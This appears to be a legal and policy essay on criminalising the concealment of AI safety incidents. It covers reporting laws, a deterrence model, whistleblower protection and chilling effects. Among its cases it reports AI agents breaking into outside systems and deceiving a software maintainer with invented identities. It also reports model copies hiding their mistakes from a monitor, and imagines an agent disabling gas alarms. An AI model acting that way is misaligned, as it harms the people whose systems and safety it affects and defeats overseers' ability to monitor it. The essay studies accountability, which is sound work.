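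The case is the best available precedent for imprisoning executives who hide a danger, but the two men had done more than keep quiet. Peter Feldman, a member of the Commission, said the day after the verdict that they had sold the dehumidifiers with false safety certification marks (Feldman (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Guilty Verdicts Against Gree Executives*). They also kept selling a product they knew could burn down a house. A jury might be more forgiving of an executive who said nothing but withdrew the product.

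Loh's lawyer complained that the Chinese parent company had pressed Loh to delay the recall and that none of its executives faced charges. The prosecutor answered, correctly, that charging people who live in China is practically impossible, but the outcome is still unfair if the lawyer's account is right. The Uber case had a similar problem, since prosecutors charged the security chief but not the chief executive who had approved the payment.

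Prosecutors have since used the reporting offense against another company. Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty to willfully failing to report defective air conditioners it had sold, and in April 2026 a court fined it $8 million, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

### California's section 387

Section 387 of California's Penal Code, in force since 1991, covers any "serious concealed danger" associated with a business practice or a product, including products not sold to consumers (full text on FindLaw). A manager who knows of such a danger has 15 days to report it to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, and to warn affected employees, both in writing. If there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm, the manager must report it and warn employees immediately.

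A danger is serious if normal or reasonably foreseeable use of the product, or exposure to the product or practice, creates a "substantial probability" of death, great bodily harm or a dangerous exposure to a hazardous substance. It is concealed if the people likely to be exposed cannot readily see it. As with the dehumidifiers, a danger can qualify before anyone is hurt.

The statute requires "actual knowledge" but defines it loosely. A manager has it if they have information that would convince a reasonable person in the same position that the danger exists. A manager who has many reports of fires therefore cannot deny knowledge by claiming to have found them unconvincing. But a manager whose subordinates never passed on the reports does not have actual knowledge under this definition.

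Two provisions make it easier to comply. A company that removes the danger within the 15 days need not report it, unless the responsible agency's own rules require a report. Prosecutors also cannot use the report against any manager in a criminal case, except one for perjury or a false statement. This only partly solves the problem that an honest report can give prosecutors their first piece of evidence, because the protection covers the report but not the emails an investigator might then find.

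A convicted manager faces up to three years' imprisonment and a $25,000 fine, and the company a fine of up to $1 million. Cal/OSHA's *Corporate Criminal Liability Act* (1991) set out how its staff should record these reports and refer them to other agencies. Prosecutions appear rare and none has become a leading case, so there is little guidance on what the section's broad terms mean. A bill to amend the section died in committee in 2020, according to LegiScan's *Dangerous business practices* (2020).

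### Cars, and the Hide No Harm Act

The American vehicle safety statute carries the longest prison term of the four but is the least useful against silence. Although its heading refers to "falsifying or withholding information", the text in the U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties* requires a person to violate section 1001, the general law against lying to the federal government, in connection with the vehicle reporting rules. Section 1001 covers concealment only by a "trick, scheme, or device", so saying nothing is not normally enough.

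Prosecutors must also prove specific intent to mislead the Secretary of Transportation about a defect that has already caused a death or serious injury. The Justice Department can bring the case only if the Secretary requests it. Breaching a separate duty to notify the government promptly of defects carries only civil penalties, according to *Feds Unlikely to Charge GM Personnel Over Ignition Defect* (2015).

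The statute also has a safe harbor that spares people the criminal penalties if they did not know at the time that the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury, and if they correct the record within a reasonable time. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets this at 30 days after the faulty report, or after the missing report was due. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs the scheme, expects about one filing a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Comments on Criminal Penalty Data Collection*. This may be because carmakers rarely break the rules, but people also have little reason to seek protection when no one is prosecuted.

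Prosecutors did not use the statute in the two cases where it seemed warranted. Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle a wire fraud charge over its handling of cars that accelerated by themselves. According to the facts published with that settlement, a Toyota employee had warned colleagues in 2010 that "someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told". Steinzor (2015) points out in *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* that no one at Toyota went to jail.

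The other case involved General Motors, which had evidence for more than a decade that the ignition switches in some of its small cars could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2015), prosecutors charged the company with a scheme to conceal a deadly defect from its regulator, but charged no employees. Texas police did charge a driver, a young woman, with reckless homicide after her car stalled and hit a tree, killing her fiancé. Steinzor writes that she pleaded guilty and spent five years on probation for a crash that a defective switch had caused.

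No one at GM faced charges, which the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan blamed on gaps in the law and "siloing" within the company, according to Claims Journal's *Problem of Corporate Siloing an Obstacle in Charging GM Employees* (2015). Different departments knew different parts of the story, much as different teams did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Brookins (2017), in *A Responsible Approach to Safety Regulation in the Automobile Industry*, considers a specific intent to mislead nearly impossible to prove in a complicated corporate case.

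Steinzor is more hopeful, arguing that GM's internal emails showed prosecutors how to build a case, partly because criminal law typically judges intent by what a reasonable person would have done. That is true of negligence, but specific intent depends on what the accused meant to do. A record of pointless meetings shows that a company was slow, but a jury would need more evidence to conclude that a particular engineer was trying to deceive the government.

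Senators Richard Blumenthal and Bob Casey tried to close the gap with the Hide No Harm Act, first introduced in 2014. It resembled section 387 but would have applied nationwide. The bill would have required a corporate officer who knew of a serious danger from a product or business practice to tell the relevant federal agency within 24 hours, and to make sure that affected employees and members of the public were warned. An officer who knowingly failed to do so could have gone to prison for up to five years.

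The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, objected that the bill would only add new crimes to existing ones, since prosecutors were already pursuing GM for misleading statements. It added that Blumenthal himself thought existing law covered GM's conduct. The objection is weakened by the fact that those laws led to no charges against any of the people involved. The laws also depended on a statement by GM, whereas the bill would have covered an officer who said nothing.

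The bill never became law. In 2015, Blumenthal and Senator Edward Markey pushed for criminal penalties in a highway bill instead, and the car industry lobbied against them, according to Common Dreams (2015). The highway bill passed that December. Brookins writes that its only notable change to carmakers' liability was to raise the maximum civil penalty, which the company would pay, from $35 million to $105 million.

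Aviation law also punishes silence less severely than lying. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting and recordkeeping violations*, an airline officer who intentionally fails to make a required report faces a fine, while one who falsifies or conceals a material fact in certain safety records faces up to five years in prison.

### One hour in China

Article 139-1 of China's Criminal Law, added in 2006, punishes people who have a duty to report a safety accident and fail to report it or report it falsely. The offense carries up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. Separate regulations require the head of a company to tell the local authorities within one hour of learning of an accident.

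For the crime to apply, the silence must also have delayed the rescue. In January 2021, managers of a gold mine in Shandong province waited about 30 hours to report an explosion that had trapped 22 miners, at least ten of whom died. Police detained managers over the delay. Silence in such a case does obvious harm, because people are alive underground and rescuers do not know to come.

As with a mine explosion, prompt reporting of a stolen model matters because governments could use the hours after the theft to limit the damage. But a mine explosion has witnesses and missing workers, so the authorities will almost certainly hear about it eventually and can work out who delayed reporting it, while they may never hear about a theft of weights.

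### Officers who knew nothing

All these laws require the accused to have known something, but American food and drug law does not, at least for minor offenses. The convictions in *Dotterweich* and *Park* relied on this rule, which lawyers call the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabeled or below strength. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich, who had played no personal part in the shipments. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The offense was a misdemeanor, and Congress had not required a guilty state of mind for it. The Court reasoned that customers cannot test medicines for themselves, so the burden should fall on those with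 a "responsible share" in the transaction.

John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it. Park asked his subordinates to deal with the problem, but the inspectors found rodents again on their next visit. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975 because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but did not.

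Neither man went to prison, but Austin DeCoster and his son Peter did. Their Iowa company, Quality Egg, sold the eggs behind a salmonella outbreak that sickened thousands of people in 2010. Both pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, and the government accepted that it had no evidence they had known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences 2–1 in 2016.

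The obvious objection to the doctrine is that it punishes people for their position rather than for anything they did wrong. Brookins, who wants individual car executives held responsible for safety failures, still considers it unfair to impose criminal penalties without proof of knowledge or intent. He would instead impose civil penalties on officers whose negligence leads to a violation. Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar he cites, defends the doctrine despite its apparent unfairness, partly because it is effective. In Park's case, the Supreme Court answered that officers accept these positions voluntarily, and that the public may expect vigilance from people who have the power to keep food safe.

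The facts of the cases also weaken the objection. Park had received a letter about the rodents. The DeCosters did not know that the eggs they sold were contaminated, but the sentencing judge found that they had known of salmonella on their farms and done too little about it. Two of the three appeal judges relied on that carelessness. Of these defendants, only Dotterweich seems to have been convicted purely for his position. But this pattern depends on prosecutors choosing their targets well. An officer who had received no warning would have to hope that prosecutors brought no charge, or prove that he or she could not have prevented the violation.

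Prosecutors can use the doctrine only alongside a statute that makes the underlying violation a crime without proof of intent. Vehicle law, for example, has no such statute, according to ABA Journal's *Feds face tough laws requiring specific intent in possible criminal case*. No such statute covers AI safety incidents either. If one did, it could apply to an officer who failed to ensure that warnings reached the people responsible for reporting them, though it would be a poor fit for concealment.

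### An agent in a government portal

The facts of the Medicare breach are useful for testing how these laws apply to model misbehavior, although nothing on the public record justifies accusing anyone at OpenAI of a crime.

Suppose instead that a California developer's AI agent enters a foreign health agency's statistics portal. The developer's head of model testing reads the logs the next morning, fully understands them and shuts the agent down. He tells nobody outside the company for 84 days, the same delay as in the Medicare case.

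One person had all the facts from the first day, so this leaves out the hardest problem in a real case, which is proving who knew.

The head of testing knew that an agent had entered a computer system without permission and could read files there. The files were statistics that nobody's treatment depended on, so there was practically no danger to life for him to know about. His silence therefore falls outside the Consumer Product Safety Act, section 387 and the Hide No Harm Act, all of which concern death or bodily injury. The Chinese offense would not apply either, since there was no workplace accident and nobody to rescue.

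The case would be more serious if the agent had entered a hospital's network and changed patients' prescription doses, because lives would be at stake. Even then, it is unclear whom the executive would have to tell. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with household goods, and an agent running on a developer's own servers is hard to describe as one. Vehicle regulators would have authority only if the model were driving a car. None of the American laws would require him to tell the hospital, although it would be in the best position to protect its patients.

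### Could section 387 already apply to an AI developer?

No court appears to have decided this question, so the answer has to come from the wording of the section, which a court could read differently.

Parts of it fit AI well. A "product" can be intangible and includes services, so it would seem to cover a model that customers use over the internet. A "business practice" could include the internal testing of an unreleased model. The definition of a manager expressly includes someone with authority over "research or testing", so it would probably cover the head of testing.

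The danger is harder to fit into the definition. Suppose tests show that a model can help a layperson make a biological weapon. The possible death toll is enormous, but the chance that any given user will try to make a weapon, let alone succeed, is tiny. A prosecutor would have to argue that this foreseeable misuse still creates a "substantial probability" of death. The section is better suited to a machine that is likely to injure whoever operates it than to a model that might someday contribute to mass deaths.

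The list of agencies is a bigger obstacle. The danger must be subject to the authority of one of the twelve kinds of agency the section names, including workplace safety, food and drug, environmental, aviation, nuclear and consumer product regulators. The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, is not on the list. Neither is any agency responsible for cybersecurity or for AI models in general. The section also requires the agency to have authority over the product or practice that creates the danger. In the hospital example, a prosecutor could point to the state health department, which is on the list and regulates hospitals, but the department does not regulate the developer's agents.

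The head of testing would also have no duty to report to Cal/OSHA if shutting down the agent removed the danger within 15 days. The shutdown might not be enough if the altered prescriptions were still in the hospital's records, because patients could still receive the wrong doses. A developer can't remove the danger from stolen weights, since it can't get every copy back, but applying the duty to a theft would raise the same problems with probability and the list of agencies.

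The section is most likely to apply where a model creates an ordinary physical danger in a workplace or a regulated product. Suppose a developer lets an agent run a chemistry laboratory, and the head of testing learns that it has been switching off the gas alarms because they interrupt its experiments. Cal/OSHA regulates the laboratory, and a gas leak could kill technicians who don't know the alarms are off. If the head of testing did not fix the alarms, he could face up to three years in prison unless he both reported the danger and warned the technicians. But he would not violate the section by concealing the same agent's ability to help a stranger make nerve gas, unless a court read "substantial probability" and the list of agencies very broadly.

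## Deterrence: when the threat of prosecution makes disclosure the better choice

The main argument for making concealment a crime is that executives who now have little to fear from staying silent would then disclose incidents. It depends on five premises:

1. An executive decides whether the company discloses an incident.
2. The executive weighs the personal cost of disclosing against the personal cost of hiding.
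3. Fines on the company add little to the executive's personal cost.
4. The threat of prosecution adds a lot.
5. Hidden incidents come out often enough for the executive to take the threat seriously.

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues along these lines from experience. Tsetis, who invests in Anthropic and xAI, used to run a company selling hair growth supplements and was legally responsible if they harmed anyone, which "kept me awake at night". Tsetis calls company fines "just another line item" and wants consequences for AI leaders who hide problems from regulators and the public, but leaves open whether these should be criminal. This is one founder's memory of being careful, so it is weak evidence of how people behave once they have something to hide.

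### The executive's calculation

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they gain from a crime with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. An executive who has just learned of an incident can make a similar comparison when deciding whether to disclose it.

Disclosing the incident costs the executive D, which covers everything from embarrassment to dismissal. If the executive hides it, there is a chance p that it comes out anyway. The executive then pays D after all, and also faces a chance q of a conviction for concealment, which would cost J. The expected cost of hiding is therefore:

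p(D + qJ)

An executive who cares only about these costs will disclose if hiding costs more than D.

With illustrative values of D = 10, q = 0.1 and J = 200, an executive whose hidden incident comes out faces an expected loss of 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 30. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss is 6 from hiding and 10 from disclosing, so the executive hides. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss from hiding rises to 12, so the executive discloses. Disclosure becomes the better choice when the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

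| Situation | Chance of discovery | Cost of disclosing | Cost if a hidden incident comes out | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment is a crime | 0.2 | 10 | 30 | 6 | Hide |
| Same law, discovery more likely | 0.4 | 10 | 30 | 12 | Disclose |
| The incident is also a crime | 0.4 | 25 | 45 | 18 | Hide |
| Concealment is a crime, with a safe harbor | 0.2 | 5 | 30 | 6 | Disclose |

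If concealment carries no penalty, J is zero and the expected loss from hiding is pD. That is less than D unless discovery is certain, so a purely selfish executive would never disclose. This is a good argument for some penalty, but real companies sometimes do better than the model predicts. Anthropic, for instance, looked for intrusions by its own models and announced them. Some executives have consciences, and a company may gain from a reputation for candor, which would make D small or even negative. The threat of prosecution is meant for executives who have neither reason to disclose.

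The third row of the table shows what happens if the law also punishes the incident. An executive who reports that agents escaped is then admitting to something punishable, so D rises to 25. The expected loss from hiding the escape is 0.4 × 45 = 18, which is less than D, so the executive goes back to hiding it even though the penalty for concealment hasn't changed.

Companies face a related problem, the subject of Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains how it works. A company that is liable for every wrong its employees commit has a reason to monitor them, because monitoring prevents some wrongs. But monitoring also makes the company more likely to pay for the wrongs it fails to prevent, and if that effect is stronger, the company is better off not monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman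 would set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, or $20 million for a $10 million harm that the authorities detect half the time.

In the last row, a safe harbor for those who report in time and in full cuts the executive's loss from disclosure to 5, while the loss from discovery is still 10 plus the risk of conviction. The executive now discloses even at p = 0.2. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the general principle in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, which is to set the penalty for people who report themselves slightly below the expected penalty for keeping quiet. They then come forward, but still have almost as much reason as before to avoid the offense. The authorities save the expense of finding them, and those who report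 face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

But the right discount depends on p, which varies from one incident to the next. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, model offenders who learn their own chance of being caught only after the offense and then decide whether to come forward. An AI executive is in much the same position. If agents have broken into another company's servers, the victim may already be investigating, whereas perhaps only a dozen employees know about a test result.

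With the numbers above and no safe harbor, the threat persuades the executive to disclose only if p is above one in three. It therefore works best on incidents that had a fair chance of becoming public anyway. The public would still hear of them sooner, which would have had some value in the Medicare case.

A legislature could also try longer sentences to deter concealment of incidents that are less likely to be discovered. At p = 0.2, J would have to more than double, from 200 to over 400, before the executive disclosed. Arlen and Kraakman give several reasons to be wary of severe but rare punishment. Research on offenders suggests that a high chance of a small penalty deters people more than a small chance of a large one. Courts may be unwilling to impose a long sentence for a fairly minor offense. Severe penalties can also frighten innocent people into pleading guilty. Increasing the chance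 of discovery avoids most of these problems, though it costs more.

### Who decides, and how long the threat lasts

The first premise holds only in some cases. Sullivan himself chose to hide the Uber breach. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled its July 5 incident did not know what other staff had seen. If so, a penalty for concealment could not have made them disclose it.

As for the second premise, executives who weigh the personal consequences may still discount a penalty that lies years away. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers may have retired or changed jobs before anyone discovers wrongdoing. They add that a manager who expects to lose the job for being honest has little to fear from losing it later. An AI executive who thinks disclosure would wreck next month's stock market listing is in a similar position.

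Criminal liability has an advantage as a deterrent because it still applies after an executive leaves the company. A jury convicted Sullivan almost five years after Uber fired him. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, so an executive who keeps an incident secret for that long may avoid prosecution.

### Do company fines affect executives?

Critics of corporate fines have good evidence. Coffee (2022) concludes in *Crime and the Corporation* that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. Buell (2017) judges in *Criminally Bad Management* that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers' behavior. California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report an AI incident would not worry a leading developer's shareholders, let alone its executives.

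The contrary view is that harm to the company also harms its executives, because they own shares. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, makes this point about the chief executives of American public companies, whose wealth falls if fines, repaid profits or a damaged reputation lower the share price. This is true, but if Coffee is right, the fine itself usually contributes little to the fall.

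Executives who own shares in their company may have another reason to hide an incident, since announcing that someone has stolen its best model could cost them far more than the fine for not announcing it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that when misconduct is profitable and deterrence is weak, managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at both the company and the managers themselves.

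The third premise is therefore mostly right, at least for American fines. Companies would find it harder to treat the EU's much larger fines as a routine expense.

### Indemnity and insurance

A personal penalty deters executives less if somebody else pays it. Companies commonly promise to indemnify their officers, which means covering legal costs and sometimes fines arising from the job. They also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers many of the same costs.

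Neither the company nor its insurer can serve a prison sentence for the executive, and both are limited in what they can cover after a conviction. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a company pay an officer's criminal fine only if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. Someone convicted of knowingly concealing an incident would struggle to meet that test. But the company can pay for lawyers during the case, provided the officer promises to repay the money if he or she turns out not to be entitled to it.

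According to *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), executives' liability insurance does not cover those whom a court has convicted, so the fraud lawsuits in the study all settled before a verdict. Executives are much less able to avoid a verdict this way in a criminal case, because they can use the insurer's money to settle with shareholders but can't pay a prosecutor to drop a charge.

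The larger the share of J that is money, the more this weakens the threat. If the company covers legal fees and fines that make up half of the 200, J falls to 100. At p = 0.4, the expected loss from hiding is then 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 8, and the executive who would have disclosed now hides.

Small fines on companies may also weaken personal liability for executives. Arlen and Kraakman reason that a company has no incentive to compensate employees in advance for the risk of punishment if it gains nothing from their wrongdoing. That is the case when the company's own penalty equals the full harm. But when secrecy protects a valuation of many billions and the fine is at most $1 million, the company gains a great deal. It could then pay executives for their risk through higher salaries or generous severance deals, which a legislature would find difficult to ban.

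### The chance of a conviction

American prosecutors often settle with a company without charging anyone who worked there. University of Virginia law professor Brandon Garrett studied agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which companies resolved criminal charges without a conviction. According to the university, he found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases. Uber's case belongs to that minority, because prosecutors charged an individual and the company resolved its own part through an agreement, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

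One in three is too high a figure for q because it covers only cases strong enough to produce an agreement with the company, and it counts charges, not all of which lead to convictions. Individuals are prosecuted even less often for staying silent about a danger.

If q is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the executive loses only 12 when a hidden incident comes out. The executive would then disclose only if the chance of discovery were above 83%. A new offense that prosecutors almost never used would change very little, whatever its maximum sentence.

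According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen favors prosecuting responsible corporate officers and believes that the United States could deter corporate crime under existing law, depending on how prosecutors use their discretion. That may be true of fraud and bribery, which are already crimes, but when an executive hides a theft of model weights by staying silent, prosecutors usually have nothing to charge, so discretion alone isn't enough.

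Sentences also vary, so an AI executive who expected probation, which Sullivan received, would put J much lower than one who expected more than three years in prison, which the Gree executives received.

### How much misconduct stays hidden

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents developers hide, but Dyck and colleagues have estimated the share of corporate fraud that stays hidden. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books thoroughly. Journalists and investors were also searching the same companies for similar fraud.

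The researchers counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, an assumption that earlier studies support. Any difference in the rate of discovered fraud should then come from the scrutiny. If fraud was discovered at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, ordinary checks were finding at most a third of it.

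The best estimate was a third, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. It is an upper limit because even the new auditors must have missed some frauds. The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29% for fraud that auditors exposed and 52% for misstatements that led the SEC to publish an enforcement release.

This matches the tipping point in the model only by coincidence, since the model's numbers are invented. The comparison with AI is also loose. A listed company must have outside auditors, and short sellers make money by exposing its lies. AI developers have neither safeguard for their safety records. Leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that includes independent audits, but Tsetis notes that it is voluntary.

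### What makes companies turn themselves in

Environmental law provides the best evidence on whether people report themselves when they fear discovery. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, under which a facility that promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another pays a reduced penalty or none. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*

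*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by the same two researchers, examines which facilities came forward. Facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had visited recently, or if the agency had taken action against them or singled them out for closer attention. Toffel and Short read the few other studies as further evidence that companies confess when they expect to be caught. This supports the model, in which a safe harbor works only if p is high enough.

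Toffel and Short found that, besides the lower fine, facilities that disclosed received less attention from inspectors afterward, especially if their records were clean, and that their compliance improved. The program may not have caused the improvement, since companies that confess may already be trying harder than others.

Most of the disclosed violations were less serious than the incidents at issue here, such as the theft of an AI developer's model. Some were failures to file a report or label hazardous materials, though others were illegal waste shipments. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent danger to the public. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, also point out that companies may fear that investigating a problem makes a regulator more likely to find it. Toffel and Short cite them for the suggestion that companies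 don't disclose significant violations because the policy is a bad deal.

Terms more generous than the EPA's have produced mixed results. Some American states gave companies immunity for violations they reported. Others gave "audit privilege", which stops the authorities from using a company's own audits against it. *Turning Themselves In*, which draws on the EPA data, found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure and none that privilege did. But *Self-Policing Statutes*, a study of state industries from 1989 to 2003, found that sweeping immunity increased toxic pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent it. Privilege tended to reduce pollution by encouraging companies to audit themselves.

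The model has the same weakness. At p = 0.4, the safe harbor cuts the executive's expected loss from an incident from 10 to 5, which weakens the incentive to spend money on prevention. Admati and colleagues similarly argue that discounts for companies that self-report can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports a model in which the relationship between reduced sanctions and deterrence is U-shaped, which would mean that moderate leniency is the worst choice. These objections are strongest against a discount on the penalty for the incident itself, because a safe harbor that removes only the penalty for concealment gives no one a reason to be careless.

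The main lesson for AI is that a safe harbor has to be more generous to attract executives if nobody inspects their companies, because they have less to fear from staying silent. The EPA offered leniency to companies that it might soon have inspected. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable inspectors.

### How AI incidents have come out

The 2026 incidents became public in several ways, and these imply very different chances of discovery.

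Victims noticed some of the attacks on their own systems. Hugging Face could easily have found its breach later, because its security software connected the early signals but did not rate the alert serious enough to call the staff on duty, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount. Hugging Face also could not tell whose model was responsible. For an executive deciding whether to hide an attack, p is the chance that somebody traces it to the company, which is lower than the chance that the victim notices.

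Executives can't count on traces of an incident going unnoticed, because outside researchers sometimes find them, as Kitts and colleagues did for RubyGems. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched the records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and found agents that had resorted to hacking when they couldn't get data normally. On three occasions between May 25 and June 21, the agents tried to exploit flaws in data providers' sites, including those of a university library and an Australian health statistics agency. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce tied two of them to the OpenAI agents through shared targets, methods and timing, and found the same pattern as early as March 6.

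Developers cannot hide what happens in somebody else's test. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 hacking evaluations on models from Anthropic and OpenAI with internet access. In ten of them, agents took unapproved actions. One agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute published the results itself.

Other incidents happen entirely inside the developer's company. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model put instructions to conceal mistakes in the summaries they used to continue their work. A monitor that checked 20% of samples caught this six weeks later. The public knows only because OpenAI reported it. The developer is the only source for half of the 16 entries in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table of evidence.

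The fifth premise is therefore plausible when an AI agent attacks outsiders and doubtful when a test produces dangerous results. Theft of weights falls in between, because the thief may or may not use or sell the model in a way that reveals the theft. When an incident leaves no trace outside the company, p depends almost entirely on the people inside it.

### Employees and whistleblower law

If each of the roughly 30 people who knew of the Uber breach had had an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one of them did would have been 26%. At 2% each, it would have been 45%. With the numbers used earlier, that small change in each employee's willingness to talk would lead an executive to disclose the incident instead of hiding it.

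Real employees are not independent of one another, because they share an employer, a legal department and often a stake in the share price. Uber kept its 2016 data breach secret for a year. Executives can also reduce the chance of discovery by telling fewer people or leaving less evidence.

AI companies have given employees strong reasons to stay quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary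 whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company says the firing was unrelated to her objection and gave a different reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that coworkers draw the same lesson from such a dismissal whether or not it was retaliation.

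Under California's SB 53, developers may not stop "covered employees" from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, either inside the company or to the authorities. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an immediate order to stop it and can recover legal fees. But Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that "covered" means only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors, consultants and outside auditors. The law also does not spell out back pay or damages, which are normal in whistleblower statutes. An engineer in another department who finds evidence of a stolen model may have to rely on California's general employment law.

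A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They would need only a good faith belief that they were reporting an AI security vulnerability or a violation, not proof that anyone had broken the law. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

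Supporters of a concealment offense could make more of how it would help employees. If concealing the theft of a model is illegal, an employee who reports the concealment is reporting a violation, so ordinary whistleblower laws are much more likely to apply. The offense would then raise p as well as J. A civil duty to disclose would also make silence unlawful, so this benefit is not an argument for prison in particular.

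Rewards for whistleblowers could raise p further. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar scheme under SB 53 would pay little because the fines are so small.

Prosecutors can also offer leniency to whichever participant reports first. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier tested this in an experiment with groups of people who had jointly caused harm, and found what they call a "race-to-the-courthouse" effect. Suppose a chief security officer orders an engineer to log the theft of a model as a routine outage. If only the first to report escapes prosecution, each has to worry that the other will call the FBI first.

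## Chilling effects: what fear of prosecution does to reporting

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful and useful conduct, such as candid reporting, because they fear prosecution. A concealment offense might lead one engineer to call the FBI promptly, as its supporters want, but lead another at the same company never to mention an odd entry in the logs.

An AI company could suffer from it in several ways, and different evidence would reveal each:

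- Staff may stop raising problems. A fall in reports doesn't prove this, because a safer company also has fewer problems to report. Researchers would need an independent count of problems, from audits or system logs, and would have to find that staff reported a smaller share of them after a prosecution.
- Capable people may refuse safety and security posts. Those posts would then stay empty longer, or pay more, than similar jobs without the legal risk.
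- Companies may flood regulators with trivial reports to protect themselves. The number of reports would rise while investigators found a smaller share of them useful.

Most of the evidence concerns the first of these, and it comes from industries that have argued about blame and reporting for decades.

### Denmark's aviation law

Danish pilots who reported safety problems in the 1990s had no legal protection from prosecution or publicity. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the reports' contents. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a director at the authority (Christensen, 2007, in *Learning from Incidents*). Air traffic controllers also kept quiet when aircraft came too close together, especially if the controllers were partly to blame, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

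Parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. Pilots, controllers and mechanics must now report safety problems and can be fined if they don't. The authority may not disclose who reported. Nobody can prosecute or discipline a person on the basis of a report filed within 72 hours.

Reports about flight operations then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and was still receiving an average of about 3,700 a year in 2007.

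This is good evidence that the old rules had suppressed reports, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from immunity, because Parliament introduced the duty, the secrecy and the immunity together. Fear of prosecution also doesn't easily explain the collapse in 1998, because pilots could already be prosecuted before 1997. The change that year was that outsiders could read the reports. AI executives might likewise fear publicity more than prosecution, and immunity would do little to reduce that fear.

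The Danish law combines non-punitive reporting of mistakes with a penalty for failing to report them, although opponents of a concealment offense sometimes cite non-punitive reporting as the alternative to one. In SKYbrary's example, if a pilot reports a dangerous situation that a controller created, the controller is safe from punishment as long as he or she reports it too.

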